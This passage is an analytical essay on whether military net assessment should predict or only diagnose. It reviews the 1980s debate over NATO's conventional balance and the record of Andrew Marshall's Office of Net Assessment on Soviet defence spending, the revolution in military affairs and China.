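Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer put suddenly into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks in the wider space. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands much more than glass. Anyone who knew these laws, and knew the thermometer was about to go into the water, could have deduced the drop in advance. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction have the same logical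 form and differ only in timing. Someone explaining an event already knows it happened and looks for the premises, while someone predicting it starts from the premises. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

Hempel and Oppenheim knew that few everyday explanations are complete enough that someone could have used them to predict the event. If someone says that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, we accept the explanation, although many cars with burst tyres stay upright. They regarded it as incomplete. A full explanation would include the state of the road, the driver's reaction and the laws of mechanics, and someone who knew all of this could have predicted the accident.

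Michael Scriven replied in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) with a medical example. Paresis is a brain disease that appears years after a syphilis infection. Syphilis is its only cause, but few people with syphilis develop it. Suppose one in ten untreated patients do. A doctor who had to predict whether each of 100 such patients would develop paresis should say "no" every time, and would be right in 90 cases. The doctor could still explain the other ten cases by the patients' syphilis, despite having predicted that they would not occur.

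Hempel objected in 1965 that syphilis is only a necessary condition of paresis, just as buying a ticket is a necessary condition of winning a sweepstake, and nobody would explain a win by pointing to the ticket. He was right that the explanation is incomplete, since the doctor can't say why these ten patients developed paresis and the other 90 did not. But it is still valuable, because it rules out other causes and shows that preventing syphilis would prevent paresis.

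Hempel was less sure that every prediction could serve as an explanation. A doctor can predict measles from white spots inside the cheeks, although the spots do not cause it. Ship-days may be a similar indicator, since a sudden rise might be a sign of a coming Soviet operation without explaining it.

Net assessment gives some support to both sides. The French collapse of 1940 fits Scriven's account, since historians can explain it although a comparison of forces would not have predicted it. The Soviet bomber bases fit Hempel's better, because the habit that explained why they were near the coast also gave good reason to expect them to stay there. Organisations repeat their routines so often that an explanation of a routine is usually also a forecast. Defeats and collapses are rare and depend on many things going wrong together, so, like paresis, they are easier to explain than to predict.

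But Scriven's example does not show that a net assessor can avoid the future altogether. His doctor explains an illness that has already appeared. A net assessor usually gives a judgment before any war, like a doctor whose patient has syphilis but no paresis. That doctor should tell the patient that he is more likely than other people to develop paresis, though still unlikely to. Scriven agreed that a doctor can predict this much.

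### Why a diagnosis might deserve more trust

To forecast the result of a war, an analyst needs the whole diagnosis and several further judgments. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that Red's army is now stronger than Blue's. If it is, she is 80 per cent sure that it will still be stronger in five years. If that is also true, she is 70 per cent sure that Red would win a war. Her confidence that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. The first claim alone is less informative but much more likely to be true. More study of the two armies may also make her more confident in that claim, but it will add little confidence to judgments that depend on choices the leaders have not made yet.

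A forecast can also fail because people believed it. If an assessor persuades Arden that Brava will have the larger submarine fleet by 2032, Arden may build enough submarines to make the forecast false. The diagnosis behind it, that Brava's shipyards were catching up, was still correct and useful. A doctor's prognosis can fail in the same way when the patient takes the doctor's advice and recovers.

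Long-range forecasting also has a poor reputation. Bracken recalls a prediction from 1950 that nobody would ever walk on the moon, and one from 1955 that the United States would need about three electronic computers. He still thinks people can get many things right with a little thought, and he wants officials to routinely ask where their organisation's current trends will lead if nobody does anything about them. He argues that in the 1930s each British decision to put off dealing with Hitler looked reasonable at the time, but together they led to disaster over several years. Answering Bracken's question requires a conditional forecast, so at least one advocate of the method does not think a diagnosis can do without such forecasts.

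### The unstated forecast

A weakness of the argument about 90 and 50 per cent is that it compares the forecast with the most certain part of the diagnosis, the claim that Red's army is stronger. Marshall's first question was whether there is a *problem*, and an assessor can't answer that without some view of what Red's strength would lead to.

Medicine has the same difficulty. A cancer's stage describes how far it has spread at the time of the scan, but specialists drew the boundaries between stages largely to separate patients with different chances of survival. Few patients would care which stage they had if every stage led to the same future. A doctor can leave the forecast unspoken because survival rates are published for each stage. No comparable rates exist for an "unfavourable" military balance, so a reader can't work out what forecast the assessor is implying.

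An assessor can exploit this without meaning to. Suppose one wrote in 1985 that the balance in Central Europe was unfavourable to NATO. No war came, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The assessor can say that the balance really was unfavourable and that the Soviets had other reasons not to attack. If NATO had fought and lost, he would have been right, and if it had won, he could have credited luck or good generals. Thomson (1988), in the RAND note *An Unfavorable Situation*, called statements that the balance is "better than other people think" analytically empty. Saying that it is "worse than other people think" is just as empty until the speaker names a war and a result.

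Michael Ward, a political scientist at Duke University, has made a similar complaint about security studies as a whole. In one article, he asks for less theory and more prediction, so that scholars can keep track of how well they understand the world. Scholars who never predict may go decades without learning that their ideas are wrong. The Dupuy Institute, an American group that compiles statistics on past battles, quotes the article with interest.

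The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows why the forecast is often the part that matters. Before the invasion, many American officials compared the two armies and expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Stigler (2025), in *Reason for Victory*, blames mistaken theories for both the American and the Russian expectations. He thinks that with a better estimate, President Biden might have chosen a very different policy before the invasion, and Russia might have gained less ground in the first months. Officials cared about the balance because it affected how long Ukraine could hold out, and so whether it was worth sending weapons. Stigler also rightly warns that a bad outcome does not prove the analysis was bad. One surprise could be bad luck, and it takes many recorded forecasts to tell whether the judgment was at fault.

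### Could NATO have held?

In the late 1980s, writers in the journal *International Security* argued about these questions in a concrete case. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more divisions and tanks in Central Europe than NATO. The question was whether a non-nuclear Soviet attack would break through West Germany's defences before NATO could bring up reinforcements. Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had answered it in the title of a 1982 article, *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*.

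His argument used the "3:1 rule", an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to be confident of breaking through. An army with a small overall lead can reach this ratio only in a few places. In an invented example, Blue defends ten equal sectors with four brigades in each, or 40 in all. Red has 48 brigades and must keep at least four in every sector to avoid a counter-attack. If Red puts the other eight into one sector, it has 12 brigades there against 4, or 3:1. If it splits them evenly between two sectors, it has only 8 against 4 in each.

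If Red mobilises faster and has 60 brigades, the same rule leaves it 20 to spare. It can then attack in two sectors, with 14 brigades against 4 in each, or 3.5:1. A modest increase in Red's total therefore gives it two promising chances of a breakthrough instead of one doubtful one. The result depends a good deal on whether NATO's governments call up their reserves soon after the Pact does.

Mearsheimer left air power out of his calculation. According to a Wikipedia bibliography of his work, he argued that it would favour NATO, so including it could only strengthen his conclusion. This simplification is reasonable as long as he was right about who would have won in the air.

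Barry Posen also thought that NATO's prospects were better than commonly supposed, but he used a more elaborate model. In *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (Posen, 1984), he argued that NATO had to begin by assessing the balance carefully if it was to spend its money wisely. He measured forces in armoured division equivalents, which score each division's weapons against those of a standard American armoured division. He then estimated how many of these units each side would lose per day, how fast the attackers would advance, and how much the front would lengthen as they did.

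In a simplified version, Red attacks along 50 kilometres of front, and Blue needs one division for every 25 kilometres, so it starts with two. If Red advances 5 kilometres a day, after ten days it has pushed a bulge 50 kilometres deep into Blue's line. Blue must now hold both sides of the bulge as well as its tip, a front of 150 kilometres, which takes six divisions. If Blue has also lost the equivalent of two divisions in the fighting, it needs eight. If Red advances only 2 kilometres a day, the front after ten days is 90 kilometres long, and Blue needs 5.6 divisions with the same losses. With seven divisions, Blue would hold against the slower advance but not the faster one.

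In *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?* (1988), Posen found that NATO's ground forces were roughly equal to the Pact's, but he made clear that this depended on crediting NATO for its greater effort in command and logistics and on making reasonable assumptions about mobilisation. Because forces that have not yet mobilised are not at the front, his claim is partly about what governments would do in a crisis, even though "roughly equal" sounds like a description of the present. The credit for command and logistics also depends on a belief about how useful they would be in battle.

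Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution rejected the 3:1 rule and built another model, in which the attacker can press harder or ease off and the defender can withdraw, depending on their losses. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2018) lists articles by Epstein, Mearsheimer and Stephen Biddle from the spring of 1988 alone.

That summer Eliot Cohen, who had worked for Marshall earlier in the decade, attacked the whole group in *Toward Better Net Assessment*, calling them optimists. He argued that they had drawn confident conclusions from doubtful data, and that their models were far more precise than anyone's knowledge of such a war could be. He also thought they had paid too little attention to how Soviet commanders planned to fight, and had taken for granted political decisions that NATO might not make in time. Skypek cites the article as a warning against relying too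 much on counts of forces, and for the view that an assessor who separates military decisions from political ones will get an incomplete picture.

Mearsheimer and Posen replied in the spring of 1989, and Cohen answered them, in a 52-page exchange called *Reassessing Net Assessment*. In the same issue of the journal, Mearsheimer defended the 3:1 rule at length, and Epstein attacked it again.

Both sides wanted to assess the balance, but they disagreed about what an assessor can know. Mearsheimer thought the number of forces, the terrain and a rule about attack and defence were enough to show that a quick Soviet victory was unlikely. Posen thought an assessor could work out how a campaign would probably go under stated assumptions, then argue about the assumptions. Cohen thought the two alliances were too complicated for this, and that an assessor would learn more from studying how each alliance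 planned, trained and made decisions.

Cohen had a good point about precision. Paul Davis reported in a 1988 RAND note that small changes in assumptions could drastically change the outcome of a simulated war in Central Europe. He wanted analysts to look at many scenarios instead of one. In the simplified model above, a difference of 3 kilometres a day in the speed of advance decided whether Blue held, and nobody in 1988 knew the speed of a Soviet advance that precisely.

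But Cohen couldn't avoid the modellers' question of who would win. To call them optimists, he had to believe that NATO's chances were worse than they said, or at least that nobody had good grounds for such confidence. Soviet doctrine and allied politics also mattered to him because they could affect the outcome. He had a view of how a war would probably go, but he had not put it in a form that others could use in calculations.

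### What can be checked without a war

The war never happened, so nobody can score the main forecast. But the modellers wrote down their steps, so others have been able to check parts of their work.

The version of the 3:1 rule that the US Army has published gives a defender at least an even chance against an attacker about three times as strong. The Dupuy Institute's *Category Force Ratios* sorts several hundred past battles by how far the attacker outnumbered the defender. Attackers won about 73 per cent of the time at ratios between 3:1 and 4:1, and about 69 per cent of the time when they outnumbered the defender by less than 3:1. The win rate therefore barely rises at 3:1, where a real threshold should produce a large jump.

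These figures show that the simple rule is too weak to justify a word as strong as "can't", though they do not quite refute Mearsheimer. Commanders usually attack when they expect to win, so those who attacked with a small advantage in numbers may have had better troops or surprise on their side. Winning a battle is also easier than breaking through a front quickly. According to Wikipedia's *John Mearsheimer bibliography*, a detailed mathematical evaluation of the rule did not appear until 1999, seventeen years after Mearsheimer first relied on it.

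The forces and plans that go into a calculation can also be checked without a war. *Mearsheimer's Folly* (White, 2017) calls some of Mearsheimer's statements about NATO's capability "clearly wrong" and argues that analyses of this kind ignored NATO's actual plans and forces. If an analyst assumes that a division will reach the front in a week, a historian can later find out whether it had the transport to do so.

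Analysts can rerun the models. In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman (2021) repeated and extended Posen's 1991 analysis of NATO's prospects. In the method they describe, an analyst chooses a question and a scenario, builds a model, assigns values to its variables, tests how much the result depends on those values and then presents the result. They recommend that an analyst who is unsure of a value use a range of values and report the range of results.

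In the simplified model, Blue's seven divisions can hold for ten days if Red advances no faster than 3.75 kilometres a day. If an analyst thinks Red's speed could be anything from 1 to 6 kilometres a day, with every speed equally likely, Blue holds in 55 per cent of the runs. Reporting that figure is more honest than reporting only that Blue holds, and a critic who thinks the range should be 3 to 8 kilometres can quickly work out that Blue's chances would fall to 15 per cent. But the analyst still chose the range by judgment, and the model still leaves out whether Blue's allies will fight. Tecott and Halterman accept that careful modelling can clarify the uncertainty of war but can't remove it.

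None of this requires an assessor to predict whether or when a war will start. Mearsheimer and Posen did not predict that either, and Marshall lost little by leaving it out, since no one knew how to predict it reliably. But an assessor does have to explain what "unfavourable" means by specifying the task, the kind of war and the amount of warning. Marshall had asked the Navy for much the same in 1974.

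## Were the Office's diagnoses right?

Marshall and his staff judged military balances for more than forty years, long enough that events should show whether they were right, but few outsiders have read their assessments. Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, put the number of full net assessments at about twenty-five and found that the government had declassified only one. His count appears in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), a hostile review of Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts's biography of Marshall, *The Last Warrior*. Much of what the public knows about the Office's record comes from Krepinevich, Watts and other former staff.

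According to Desch, Krepinevich and Watts credit Marshall above all with three judgments: that the Soviet military took a larger share of the economy than the CIA believed, that new technology was about to change warfare, and that China would become a major rival of the United States. Admirers of net assessment often add that American bombers led the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence than it could afford.

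### The Soviet military burden

A country's defence burden is the share of its output that goes to the military. Economists usually measure output by gross national product (GNP), roughly the value of everything a country produces in a year. The Soviet government published a false defence budget. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calculates that the published figure for 1980 was only 2.8 per cent of GNP.

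The CIA therefore made its own estimates. Its analysts counted Soviet ships, tanks and soldiers and worked out what the same forces would cost in the United States. Where they did not know Soviet prices, they converted the dollars into rubles, using ratios that depended on how efficient they thought Soviet military industry was. Then they divided the total by Soviet GNP. In the early 1970s they arrived at 6 to 8 per cent.

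The ratios mattered a great deal. Suppose an American shipyard would charge $100 million for a warship. An analyst who thinks Soviet yards are very efficient might use a ratio of 0.4 rubles to the dollar and put the Soviet cost at 40 million rubles. If the right ratio is 0.8, the ship cost 80 million. The navy's share of the burden doubles, although the Soviet Union has no more ships.

On 18 September 1975, Marshall wrote to Richard Kaufman of the Joint Economic Committee of Congress that the burden was much more likely to be 10 to 20 per cent. He gave his reasons in an attached paper, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) has since released. Soviet officials set prices by decree, and the military got the best scientists without paying their full value. Other ministries paid for some military activities, including 75,000 to 100,000 instructors who trained boys before they were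 called up. Forces near the Chinese border cost about 50 per cent more than similar forces elsewhere. The CIA had just found that the basic structure of major Soviet warships cost more than twice as many rubles as it had thought. New intelligence also suggested that total Soviet defence spending in several years had been about double the American estimates.

Others had also found the old figure odd. In the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, analysts described a "GNP paradox". Soviet output was about half of American output and Soviet military programmes were at least as large as American ones, yet the two countries seemed to spend about the same share of output on defence. A country with half the output that buys as much should be spending twice the share. Part of the paradox came from mixing ruble and dollar prices, because Soviet conscripts cost little in rubles but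 a great deal at American wages. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* lists two figures that people had used for the Soviet burden, 8 per cent in rubles and 11 per cent in dollars.

In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet GNP spent on defence since 1970 from less than 8 per cent to between 11 and 13. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, explains that about 90 per cent of the increase in the ruble figures came from a better understanding of prices and costs, not from the discovery of larger forces. The Soviet military was costing the country more than Americans had thought, but it was no stronger.

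Marshall was right about the direction of the error and said so in writing eight months before the CIA published its revision, but he was not the only one to see it. According to Harrison, the CIA maintained that it would have made the revision anyway as it updated its prices. Marshall's letter partly supports this. He reported that the agency had already lost confidence in the old figure, and some of his best evidence came from the CIA's work on ships.

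It is harder to say whether his number was right. These are the main estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Years covered | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, before the revision | Early 1970s | 6–8% |
| Marshall in 1975 | Mid-1970s | 10–20% |
| CIA, after the revision | 1970–75 | 11–13% |
| Critics of the CIA, in Business Week | 1975 | 14–15% |
| CIA, as given by Harrison | 1980 | 15% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 1980 | 15–17% |
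| Soviet government, as revised in 1989 | 1980 | 8% |
| A disputed Soviet document | 1980 | 22–25% |

There is good reason to distrust the figures that the Soviet government released in 1989, which would make the old CIA estimate about right and Marshall wrong. Dmitri Steinberg, an economist who consulted Soviet statisticians and former defence managers in 1990 and 1991, found that subsidies hid more than half the cost of Soviet weapons. In 1988 the budget showed 34 billion rubles for weapons and equipment, but the real cost was about 79 billion. Marshall had described underpricing of this general kind in 1975, so his explanation has held up better than any single figure.

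The disputed document is a photocopied report, dated January 1981, that reached the economist Peter Wiles unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. Harrison thinks its figures would put the burden at a fifth to a quarter of GNP, but nobody has confirmed that it is genuine, and he suspends judgment. The burden would also be higher if the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed. In Reason's *Revenge of the Skeptics*, an economist named Ericson calculates that if Soviet output was only half to two-thirds of the CIA's figure, the burden was 25 to 30 per cent.

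Most independent estimates for 1980 fall between 13 and 17 per cent, well within Marshall's range. But his range was wide. An estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is much more likely to be right than one of 11 to 13 per cent, though it is less useful to a secretary of defence.

Marshall did worse on the trend. He told Kaufman that the estimates of the Soviet effort's absolute size deserved little confidence, but that the general trends seemed reliable and the effort had grown steadily since at least 1964. This was a fair description of the past. According to Noren, however, the CIA later found that Soviet weapons purchases had levelled off from about 1976, almost immediately after Marshall wrote. The CIA kept expecting total spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year and did not announce the correction until 1983. Many in the Pentagon resisted it because President Reagan's military build-up was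 accelerating. In February 1982 a correspondent had warned Marshall, in a letter released by the CIA (1982), that he thought the agency was about to discover another huge underestimate, with a burden near 20 per cent in 1980.

Krepinevich and Watts suggest that Marshall's pursuit of an accurate figure for the Soviet military burden may have been his most important contribution to American strategy in the last decade of the Cold War. But it is difficult to name a decision that the figure changed. A high burden could mean that Soviet leaders were determined to win and the United States should arm faster, or that their economy was under strain and the United States could wait. Marshall wrote in 1975 that nobody could say persuasively whether the burden was great or small without knowing much more about how Soviet leaders felt it.

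In *The Brain of the Pentagon*, a Defense One tribute published after Marshall's death in 2019, Eliot Cohen makes the broader claim that the United States sharply cut its estimate of the size of the Soviet economy in the mid-1980s because of émigré economists whom Marshall had hired and orthodox economists had ignored. One émigré, Igor Birman, recalled that people began talking about Soviet economic problems only in 1981 or 1982. Trachtenberg (2018) quotes him as an example of the widespread belief that Western experts had missed the decline. That belief is unfair to the CIA, at least on growth. By Noren's account, its analysts reported a slowdown in industry in 1964, warned in 1970 of "strongly diminishing" returns to investment, and in 1977 called a marked fall in growth almost inevitable. The émigrés may still have been right that the economy was smaller than the CIA thought.

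### Did American bombers exhaust the Soviet economy?

Marshall had expected new American bombers to keep the Soviets spending on air defence. Later admirers went further and said that imposing such costs hastened the Soviet collapse. To support that claim, one has to show that the bombers made the Soviets spend more than they otherwise would have, that the extra spending hurt them more than the bombers cost the United States, and that it did enough damage to matter in 1991.

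There is good evidence that the Soviets spent heavily on air defence. The spending was arguably wasteful, since American missiles could destroy Soviet cities whether or not bombers got through. Defending a country against nuclear attack is expensive in any case. Noren cites an American study of defending the United States against Soviet attack. For every extra dollar the Soviets spent on attacking American industry, the United States would have had to spend $3 to protect 70 per cent of it, or $1 to protect 40 per cent.

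It is much less clear how much of the Soviet spending the bombers caused, and Marshall's own diagnosis makes their effect harder to prove. If air defence was an old Soviet habit, as he thought, the Soviets would have spent a lot on it anyway. Suppose they would have spent 10 billion rubles a year out of habit, and spent 12 billion because the Americans built a new bomber. The bomber then added 2 billion, and crediting it with the whole 12 billion would exaggerate its effect sixfold.

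Desch accuses Marshall of contradicting himself. In the 1950s and 1960s Marshall criticised the idea that each side's weapons were mainly a response to the other's, but in 1999 he said that "every action creates a reaction". The two views are compatible if an organisation reacts to its rival in its own habitual way, though anyone who holds both still has to say how large the reaction was.

The bomber could have been a good bargain even if the Soviet reaction was small. If it cost the United States the equivalent of 3 billion rubles a year and the American economy was twice the size of the Soviet one, the burden was about the same as 1.5 billion rubles would have been for the Soviets, who were spending 2 billion in response. If they had spent only 1 billion, the United States would have hurt itself more than its rival, unless it wanted the bombers for other reasons.

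The claim about the collapse is the weakest. Harrison sets out a model that seems to support it. In it, a government must invest enough to replace worn-out machinery, let people consume enough to keep them loyal, and buy enough weapons to deter an attack. If American military spending rises, the government needs more weapons. Once the three requirements together exceed what the country can produce, the government cannot meet them all, and the economy or the regime may fail.

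Harrison doubts this because countries rarely have such sharp limits. Germany roughly tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 under heavy bombing, and its economy did not collapse until 1945. More importantly, the timing is wrong. Gorbachev decided in the late 1980s that the Soviet Union could manage with less military force, which should have relieved the pressure, yet the economy began to collapse in 1990. A heavy military burden also doesn't necessarily slow growth for good. If military spending comes out of consumption, people are poorer but the economy can grow at the same rate as before. If it comes out of investment, growth should slow for a time and then recover under standard assumptions, though these may not have held in the Soviet system.

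The flat weapons purchases also count against the claim. If American programmes were forcing the Soviets to spend ever more, purchases should have risen in the early 1980s. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites work arguing that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev came to power. A defender of the claim could answer that the leaders imposed the cap because they were already under strain, or that air defence grew at the expense of other weapons. Both are possible, but in either case the bombers were not raising total spending, which is how they were supposed to have done the damage.

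An official can accept all of this and still believe Marshall's original diagnosis, because the Soviets did have a costly attachment to air defence. Whether exploiting that attachment was wise depends on the risk of war as well as the effect on budgets. New bombers that frightened Soviet leaders into buying missiles might also have made them quicker to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

### The military-technical revolution

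Soviet officers wrote in the early 1970s about a "military-technical revolution", and Marshall took the idea from them. In 1992 Krepinevich, then on his staff, completed the Office's assessment of it. He argued that precision weapons, sensors and computer networks would transform warfare, but only for armed forces that also changed how they organised and fought. Marshall's circle later preferred the phrase "revolution in military affairs". A retired American officer told Desch about a Pentagon joke that the new name was meant to hide the idea's Soviet origin.

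Cohen says Marshall anticipated what the information revolution would do to warfare, and that Russian and Chinese officers came to Washington hoping to learn what he saw coming next. In *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, a review of a 2020 book of essays, Hoffman praises Marshall for using the idea to challenge complacent assumptions. Marshall was right about the broad direction of change, since guided weapons, drones and digital networks are now central to major wars.

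However, an American official in 1992 could have suspected this without a secret study, because the United States had beaten Iraq the year before with few losses and had made prominent use of guided weapons. Krepinevich and Watts say that Marshall expected the easy victory. A 1990 paper recording that expectation would be much better evidence of foresight than an assessment written after the war.

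The assessment is also hard to score because nobody has agreed on what counts as a revolution. If an army buys guided missiles but keeps its old divisions and still wins, a supporter can say that the army has not yet completed the revolution, and a sceptic can say that none was needed. In 1999, after almost twenty years of work on the subject, Marshall conceded that analysts still lacked a framework and adequate models for judging the effect of information warfare. In an article listed by CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn still asks what makes such a revolution revolutionary and whether one is under way. Others could have checked the assessment if it had included a judgment such as "by 2005, a force with guided weapons will usually defeat a force twice its size that lacks them".

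The idea influenced policy through Donald Rumsfeld, secretary of defence from 2001 to 2006, who admired Marshall and was enthusiastic about high-technology forces. In 2003 such forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but the United States then failed to control the country. Desch thinks it is hard to separate Rumsfeld's enthusiasm, which Marshall had encouraged, from the failed occupation. But Krepinevich's diagnosis was about how armed forces fight each other, and the invasion fitted it. An army that can destroy tanks from far away may still have too few soldiers to police a city, and nothing in the 1992 argument implied otherwise. It would therefore be unfair to call the diagnosis false because of the occupation. Krepinevich and Watts add that Marshall had doubts about the plans for the war. Still, he had promoted the idea as well as assessed it, so he bears some responsibility for how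 people used it.

### China

In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered the Office to close. Weeks later CNAS, a Washington research institute, published its defence of the Office. CNAS recalls that in the 1990s most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community. The Office's analysts studied the Chinese leadership and concluded that China meant to build the forces needed to overturn the American-led order. CNAS calls these findings "prescient".

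At least half of this judgment has come true. China has built large and modern forces, and the missiles facing Taiwan that Bracken counted were an early part of them. The other half concerns what Chinese leaders wanted in the 1990s. Their later behaviour is some evidence for it, but leaders can also become more ambitious as their country grows stronger. An analyst who expected only the growth in Chinese forces would have predicted much the same events.

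Desch accepts that the rise of China is the main strategic challenge for the United States but gives the Office less credit for seeing it, because many other strategists reached the same conclusion without net assessments. He also argues that China looked for cheap ways to counter a stronger opponent's advantages, as weaker powers often have, rather than building the kind of force Marshall had expected from the revolution in military affairs.

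Another reason for caution is that Marshall tended to take a dark view of rivals. An analyst who warns about every large rival will eventually be right about one of them. To judge how impressive the warning about China was, we would need a list of all the countries and dangers the Office warned about in the 1990s, including the threats that never materialized.

The warning seems to have changed little at the time. Hoffman writes that the Office's studies "materially shaped" the Pentagon's plans, including the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia first. If the Office was right in the 1990s, the government took about twenty years to act fully on its diagnosis.

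### Misses, and the case against Marshall

The Office's clearest miss was terrorism. Desch argues that Marshall's preoccupation with China and new technology in the 1990s led him to ignore the threat behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Choosing which questions to study was part of the Office's method, so the miss counts against the method even if, as a defender could say, the Office existed to compare long-term rivals and al-Qaeda was a matter for intelligence agencies. Bracken had criticised General Motors for the same mistake of watching the familiar competitor.

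Desch also quotes a 1972 RAND report in which Marshall called the arms competition with the Soviet Union "for planning purposes, endless". The competition ended nineteen years later, but this does not show that Marshall was simply wrong, since a planner may sensibly prepare for a long contest without believing that it will last for ever. The qualification "for planning purposes" also makes his statement nearly impossible to refute.

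Marshall made a more testable judgment in his 1975 letter to Kaufman. He wrote that recent trends implied that Soviet forces could no longer be viewed as large in quantity but second-rate in quality. The American victory over Iraq's largely Soviet-equipped army in 1991 makes this look doubtful, though it does not settle the matter, because Iraqi crews were worse trained than Soviet ones and many of their weapons were old. Marshall's Office also sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed serious ethnic divisions in the Red Army. His supporters can cite the interviews as proof that he saw Soviet weakness, but they could have cited the letter if the Soviet army had turned out to be excellent.

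Desch finds it strange that Marshall thought a long and costly competition so urgent if he knew that the Soviet economy was in trouble and its army was weak. One answer is that a country can be dangerous for years before its weaknesses limit what it can do. That is reasonable, but it is consistent with a strong, weak or collapsing Soviet Union, so the actual outcome does little to confirm it.

Desch is less convincing when he complains that Marshall wrongly believed the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did. In 1975 Marshall argued that the CIA had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet military production. Desch also sees opportunism in a 1991 letter in which Marshall told the CIA that its estimates had been the main basis for his Office's comparison of military investment. But Marshall had always separated the Soviet military burden, measured in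 rubles, from the relative size of the two military efforts, measured in dollars. He already thought the trends in the dollar figures were reliable in 1975, so he could consistently use those figures while rejecting the ruble ones.

Some of the strongest replies from Marshall's defenders concern what to expect from such an office. Cohen says Marshall accepted that exploration would produce some intellectual "dry holes". This is a good defence of a research budget, since a few excellent studies could justify many poor ones, but it would be stronger if outsiders could count the poor ones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019) credits Marshall with seeing trends that have shaped the present world, and also says that he considered predictions a dangerous foundation for national security. His admirers cannot easily credit him with foreseeing events and also say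 that nobody should judge him by whether they happened.

Former staff are more willing to criticise Marshall over his influence. Krepinevich and Watts (2015), in *The Last Warrior*, concede that he did little to calm other officials' mistrust and that his influence suffered. Cohen says that some secretaries of defence neither understood the Office's work nor cared about it, while Schlesinger and Harold Brown treasured it. Desch looked through the memoirs of the secretaries Marshall had served and found only a perfunctory mention by Brown and warm praise from Rumsfeld. The memoirs are weak evidence, since a secretary could have valued secret work without mentioning it, but they do not suggest that Marshall shaped many of the secretaries' decisions.

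The people who describe the Office's diagnoses also have an interest in how they are judged. Desch reports that the research centre where Krepinevich and Watts worked got almost $3 million a year from Marshall's Office, about 40 per cent of its budget. The funding does not make their account false. They had read papers that Desch had not, and Desch himself disagreed with Marshall's hawkish politics. But people who admired Marshall, and in some cases depended on his Office's money, chose which of his judgments the public would hear about.

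### What a fair test would look like

Most of the Cold War assessments describe forces that no longer exist, so the government could release many of them at little risk. Historians should ask for every assessment from a fixed period, such as 1973 to 1991, because a selection by former staff would probably favour the successes. Historians can learn a lot from a single released paper, such as the 1974 comments on the Navy's assessment, but they would need more papers to judge how often its author was right.

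Readers who do not know which agency wrote each paper should then list its claims before anyone looks up what happened. They should sort the claims by kind and count those too vague to score. If half of the Office's claims are too vague, that is itself an important finding. They also need a rule for scoring estimates given as ranges. If the true Soviet burden in the early 1970s was 12 per cent, both Marshall and the revised CIA estimate were right, and the CIA deserves more credit because its range was narrower. If it was 16 per cent, only Marshall was right.

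The Office's score means little without a comparison. Any analyst could have said correctly that the Soviet Union had more tanks, so the useful cases are those where the Office and the CIA disagreed. Suppose historians find 30 such disagreements and the Office was right in 20 of them. If the two were equally good, the Office would do at least that well only about one time in twenty. If it was right in 17, luck could easily explain the result. The 30 disagreements may also be weaker evidence than 30 independent ones, because one mistaken belief about Soviet prices could produce ten wrong claims.

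Historians would have to judge the policies separately, using the records of decisions as well as the assessments. For the bombers, they would look for American papers that cite the Soviet habit as a reason to build them. They would then search Soviet planning records for air defence orders that officials added after learning of a new American bomber, and compare the cost of those orders with the bomber's cost.

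## Who can check a net assessor's judgment?

Until historians get the files for such a test, a secretary of defence who receives a net assessment has to decide how far to trust the people who wrote it. A net assessor can't offer a track record like a surgeon's count of operations and recoveries, because nobody lives long enough to judge more than two or three thirty-year rivalries and see how they end.

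### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about experts. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets out when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied people with good intuitions, such as a fire officer who ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The living room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, but the officer had felt only that something was wrong. The real fire was in the basement. Kahneman had studied bad intuitions, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he watched candidates tackle a group exercise and felt sure which of them would make good officers, but his ratings barely predicted how they did at officer school.

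Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled judgment requires an environment regular enough that the signs a person notices are reliably connected with what happens next, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires obey physics, and a fire officer who misjudges one usually finds out within minutes. Kahneman learned every few months how his candidates were doing, but an hour's exercise revealed so little about a future officer that the feedback could not teach him much. He remained confident anyway, so confidence is a poor guide to skill.

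A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples, because good moves reliably improve the odds even though they sometimes fail. A tank commander can therefore be an expert at tank battles. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was more like picking individual shares, where there is almost nothing to learn.

Experience helps a net assessor with some judgments more than others. Budgets and bureaucratic routines change slowly, so someone who has studied several navies may notice early that a shipbuilding programme is in trouble. It is harder to judge whether one great power will overtake another, because there are few precedents and they differ in too many ways to support a dependable rule.

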